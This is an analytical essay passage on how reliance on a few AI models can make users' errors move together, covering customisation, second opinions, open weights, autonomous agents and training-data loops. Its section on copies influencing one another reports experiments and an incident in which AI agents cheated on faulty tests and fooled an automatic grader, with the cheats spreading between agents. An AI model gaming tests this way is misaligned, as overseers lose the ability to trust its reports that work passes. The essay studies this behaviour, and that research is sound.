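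"Access" can also mean either using models or building them. A million more people using the same three models would satisfy premise 1 without adding a supplier. Some supporters of wide access want more suppliers too. SCAI's *Question 7*, from a Singapore government conference, recommends lowering the barriers for new developers. Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* opposes limits on who can build powerful AI, partly because such limits would leave many applications dependent on one model, and it cites the Windows worms as a warning. But building is getting harder. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, puts the full cost of training a new frontier model in the billions of dollars, out of reach of the universities where much of the field began.

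Premise 3 could fail even if every actor stayed independent. *Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop* (December 2025) contrasts "AI monotheism", in which one system dominates, with "AI polytheism", in which many compete, and raises the question of whether human values would survive the competition. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) concludes that neither concentrated access nor wide diffusion is automatically safe, since the outcome depends on whether people can contest decisions and hold the powerful to account. The history of shared tools provides little evidence about whether people can do so.

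### Different users get different answers

Every subscriber to a news agency received the same dispatch, but a model's answer depends on each user's instructions and data. Two lawyers on opposite sides of a case can ask the same model for help and get opposing arguments. This keeps them independent if the supplier lets users' instructions take precedence and if those instructions differ on the points where the model could mislead them.

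Suppliers mostly let users' instructions prevail. OpenAI's published Model Spec, revised in October 2026, describes how its models should behave. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers who build applications direct the model within them, and users direct its work within the developers' limits. Parekh adds that everything except the firm safety limits is a default that developers and users can change.

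It is less clear that users' instructions differ where it matters. Nobody can write instructions for every situation, and OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models should exercise good judgement when the instructions don't cover something. All users then rely on the same model's judgement. The two lawyers asked for opposite conclusions, but both may be relying on the model to decide which cases are relevant. There is little public evidence on how many people change the defaults. The experiments on metaphors suggest that asking for something unusual restores only part of the variety.

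*AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* (2026) raises the further concern that a system can serve many users and produce varied outputs while still imposing one way of dividing up the world, a fault it calls "ontological flattening". American economics textbooks had a similar problem. They differed in their politics, but the two that most overstated Soviet growth relied on the same simple model.

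Customised answers can still lead people to act alike, as value at risk shows. Each bank got a figure for its own portfolio, much as a chatbot user gets a personal answer, yet volatile prices could still push many banks to sell together. A bank with spare capital could avoid selling. Users' own facts and aims should protect them in much the same way, until one event changes everybody's answer.

### Second opinions and private copies

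Few newspapers could afford to subscribe to two news agencies, but anyone can ask a second AI model the same question in seconds. The second answer helps only if people ask for it and the two models make different mistakes.

The evidence on whether models make independent mistakes is discouraging. If two models' errors have a correlation of 0.4, roughly the average that Kohli found among nine models, the pair is equivalent to about 1.4 independent models. *Scaling Sameness* (2026), by the Australian research institute Gradient Institute, warns that a shared failure looks exactly like successful confirmation, because every model gives the same answer with high confidence and none signals a problem. It recommends mixing methods, for instance by adding human reviewers and rule-based checks, because a different company's model may not be different enough.

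People may not ask for a second answer either. Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* cites research finding that closed models, which customers can use only through the supplier, account for about 80% of usage and 96% of revenue. By these figures, customers pay about six times as much per unit of usage for closed models as for open ones, which often perform comparably. Brookings attributes this to suppliers locking in developers. Customers who don't switch to save that much money seem unlikely to consult a rival just to check an answer.

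*Beyond Monoliths* (2025) proposes combining many specialised models instead of relying on a few general ones, but it describes a market in which specialists struggle to reach customers. It also cites a study finding that models misrepresent their own abilities and their advantages over competitors. Someone who asks a model whether to try another may therefore get a biased answer.

One argument for the analogy is that investors in mortgage securities already had free second opinions. Most tranches had two or three ratings to compare, and the agencies were wrong together. AI models are probably less alike than the agencies were, although the correlation between ratings and the correlation between models' errors measure different things.

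Some developers let anyone download a model's weights, the numbers set by training. A customer who does so can alter the model and run it privately, and the supplier can't then change it. By contrast, AP subscribers' copy changed when the agency stopped using one term. Downloadable weights would protect independence on a large scale if many organisations ran such models, altered them in ways that removed the shared faults, and were willing to keep an old version while others moved to better ones.

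The 80% figure leaves at most a fifth of usage for open models. Altering a model may also leave many of its patterns unchanged, since base models from different developers already tend to use some of the same metaphors. *Why open AI systems are actually closed and why this matters* finds that openness lets outsiders inspect and extend a model but doesn't by itself change the concentration of power in the industry. Chatham House notes that a model can be developed in the open, citing BLOOM, a language model that more than 1,000 researchers helped build in 2022.

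Isolation from the supplier also has a drawback, as the owners of unpatched computers found when the Slammer worm struck. A private copy of a model avoids bad updates but also misses fixes, and a developer who discovers a dangerous flaw can't recall the copies. The Knight First Amendment Institute supports open releases but concedes that they might make a superintelligent AI harder to control.

### One model in many fields

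Most of the precedents concern one industry, so people outside it could catch the mistake. The Foreign Office in London issued a warning about the false armistice report, and an analyst at an investment firm found the flaw in Fitch's mortgage model by asking Fitch's staff about house prices. A foundation model can serve both the company that makes an error and the auditor, lawyer and journalist who might find it. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Neural Network Effects* attributes this to economics, since a model is very expensive to train but cheap to run, and can be adapted for many industries.

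Suppose that an auditor, a lawyer and a journalist each miss a certain kind of error 20% of the time. If they judge separately, all three miss it 0.8% of the time. Now suppose that on some fraction r of cases they all follow the same model, which is also wrong 20% of the time, and that they judge separately on the rest. Their errors then have a correlation of r, and all three miss the error with probability

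0.2r + 0.008(1 − r)

The table also shows what happens when a fourth person checks.

| Correlation between errors | All three miss it | Fourth checker uses the model too | Fourth checker works without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 0.1 | 2.7% | 2.1% | 0.5% |
| 0.4 | 8.5% | 8.1% | 1.7% |
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 4% |

At a correlation of 0.4, adding another person who uses the model hardly reduces the remaining risk, while adding one who works without it removes four-fifths of it. That person has to keep the skill to do so. On the podcast Cheeky Pint (*Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence*, 2026), Altman described a day when OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, stopped working. When the host joked that everyone had forgotten how to code, Altman said it wasn't quite that bad, but it had made people wonder.

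People's mistakes were never fully independent, as Hedden and Raghavan's objection about hiring managers shows. The general fear described in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), that a few similar systems making the same mistakes will replace many human decision-makers making different ones, therefore overstates the change.

Auditors, lawyers and journalists all used Windows, but it didn't shape their professional judgement. Economics textbooks are a closer match for foundation models, because many future officials, investors and reporters took the same introductory course. If they had all remembered what it said about Soviet growth, they would have been poor checks on one another. But there is evidence that students remembered little of their economics, so the course is a weaker precedent for an assistant that people consult while making a decision.

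### Models that decide and act

An editor chose whether to print a dispatch, but an AI agent can change a program, place an order or reject an application without a person first deciding whether to act on its output. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, expects some institutions to combine people and agents and others to consist only of agents, wherever these are faster or cheaper. It notes that current institutions are built around oversight at human speed.

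*Reframing AI Loss of Control* describes several failures of Amazon's online shop within days of one another in March 2026. Amazon had made its own coding agent, Kiro, mandatory for most of its engineers and had cut many corporate jobs. Internal documents linked the failures to changes made with AI, but Amazon disputed that its AI tools were at fault. Even if the documents are right, the case involves one company using one tool, so it shows how automated action can fail repeatedly but is little evidence that separate companies would fail together.

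Some of the precedents also included tools that act, and those precedents failed fastest. CrowdStrike's software crashed its customers' computers without anyone having to approve what it did. Portfolio insurance specified exactly how much its users should sell, but in 1987 they sold only a small fraction of that. An agent with authority to trade might have tried to sell the rest. Few British financial firms gave their agents that much autonomy in 2026.

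### Copies that influence one another

Agents can also see what other agents have done. Breed's newspapermen read each other's papers, and would have become alike even if they had used different news agencies. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents to test whether copies of an AI model influence each other in a similar way.

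Each agent had to write a program and could run a set of tests on it. One test expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade writing code to suit a particular test and told the agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent that passed the faulty test had therefore almost certainly cheated. Vaid had other AI models check the suspicious programs without telling them which condition each program came from.

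Some agents could open a record of their teammates' work from the previous round, where programs that passed the tests were automatically labeled as accepted. The table combines several experiments with one OpenAI model, so only large differences are meaningful.

| What the agent saw | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because it worked alone | 7% |
| A record containing only honest work | 4% |
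| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| The same, plus a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A teammate's cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |

All these agents were copies of one model with the same rule in their instructions. Tested one at a time, they would have looked like a group in which about one in fourteen cheats. Their behavior changed with the record. Vaid gives two explanations, and the results support both. An accepted cheat works as permission, which would explain why the label mattered so much. A cheat also shows how to pass an impossible test, which would explain why many agents copied one even after a reviewer had rejected it.

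A larger experiment placed 256 agents in a network, each able to see the work of six neighbours, with no labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted honest agents never did. On the first problem, the share of cheats among the others rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. The spread depended heavily on the task. On the second problem, nobody copied the cheat, and all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

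Warnings helped most when they came early. When an honest agent had pointed out the faulty test in the team's chat, 20% of agents cheated after seeing an unlabelled cheat, compared with 82% if the cheat had already been accepted. In the network, cheating stayed at 12% with warnings.

One result supports using models from several suppliers. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat, so a mixed team would have contained some agents that refused to cheat. But Vaid notes that another study, which used an earlier Claude model and a different OpenAI model, found Claude copying cheats far more often, so models differ, but one company's are not always safer. A few agents that refuse may also make little difference once the others have seen a cheat accepted.

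Something similar has happened outside Vaid's experiments. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, describes a Google DeepMind project in which 100 agents worked on mathematical problems together. One found a way to fool the automatic grader, and within half an hour the trick had spread through the agents' shared library and they had "solved" every remaining problem. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* cautions that in such cases, agents that come across others' tricks may already have been looking for ways to cheat. That can't explain Vaid's main results, because Vaid decided which agents saw a cheat.

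The experiments provide much less evidence about people, since no human took part. Vaid predicted how agents would behave from research showing that people break rules more readily when they see others do so with approval, so the agents' behaviour isn't new evidence about people. Anthropic itself also describes agents as unlike people in many ways. The agents shared a task, a set of instructions and a record, which makes them more like the staff of a single firm than like rival organisations. Separate users with different aims would have to share something like that record, such as a public code library, before a cheat could pass between their agents. Vaid also didn't test whether a person would accept an agent's cheat after seeing it.

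Much of this has precedent. People already copy one another when it is safer to be wrong together than alone, as the newspaper editors Breed studied did, so copying among agents would add to a habit their users already have. The larger difference is speed, because a newspaper's choices took a day to reach its imitators, and agents could copy one another much faster.

### Influence without a label

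A bond rating carried the name of the agency that issued it, and a school knew whose textbook it was using. By contrast, an email, news report or legal argument drafted by AI often carries no sign of the model used. Readers who find the same claim in several such texts may therefore mistake it for independent confirmation when they all came from the same model.

Newspapers often left the AP's name off its dispatches too, but Djourelova could find the copies by matching text. That method will often miss AI's influence, because a model can express the same idea in different words each time. In one of Vaid's experiments, every agent that cheated wrote its own code, so a reader comparing the programs word for word would have had trouble seeing that one idea had spread through the team.

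### Updates and training data

A supplier's change to a hosted model can reach all its users without their doing anything. OpenAI's October revision of its Model Spec changed some of the defaults for everyone who hasn't chosen otherwise. Such changes may not take full effect at once, because OpenAI admits, according to Parekh, that its models don't yet fully follow the document. Some customers can also stay on one version, at least for a time, as Vaid did by fixing the version of each OpenAI model. A central change can even increase variety, as when the same revision removed most of the detailed rules on style so that a model's style could follow each user's preferences.

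CrowdStrike's update and the third edition of Russia's history textbook show that one change can reach everyone, and that a correction can spread just as fast. The AP's ban on one term is a more useful comparison because it barely affected what daily papers' own reporters wrote. If a newspaper used one model both to edit agency reports and to draft its own articles, a similar change to the model would affect both.

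A model's output can also end up in the data that trains later models. Textbook authors created a similar loop when they copied the fox terrier comparison from one another for most of a century. Such a loop makes writing less varied if each round exaggerates what it copies. Suppose 20% of human writers use a certain metaphor, and each model uses it one and a half times as often as its training data do. The first model uses it 30% of the time. If half of the next model's data come from the first model and half from people, the metaphor makes up 25% of the data and 37.5% of the new model's output. Repeating this brings the share to 43% in the third model and eventually close to 60%. If each model instead reproduced the proportions in its data, the share would stay at 20%.

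These numbers are invented, but there is some evidence for parts of the mechanism. Fortier and colleagues showed that a small model can exaggerate a metaphor it already favours, and Schaeffer and colleagues suspected that most of the answers they collected online came from AI. However, developers can filter their data, and the real rate of exaggeration may be close to one. Vaid leaves open whether an accepted cheat does lasting harm to models trained on it.
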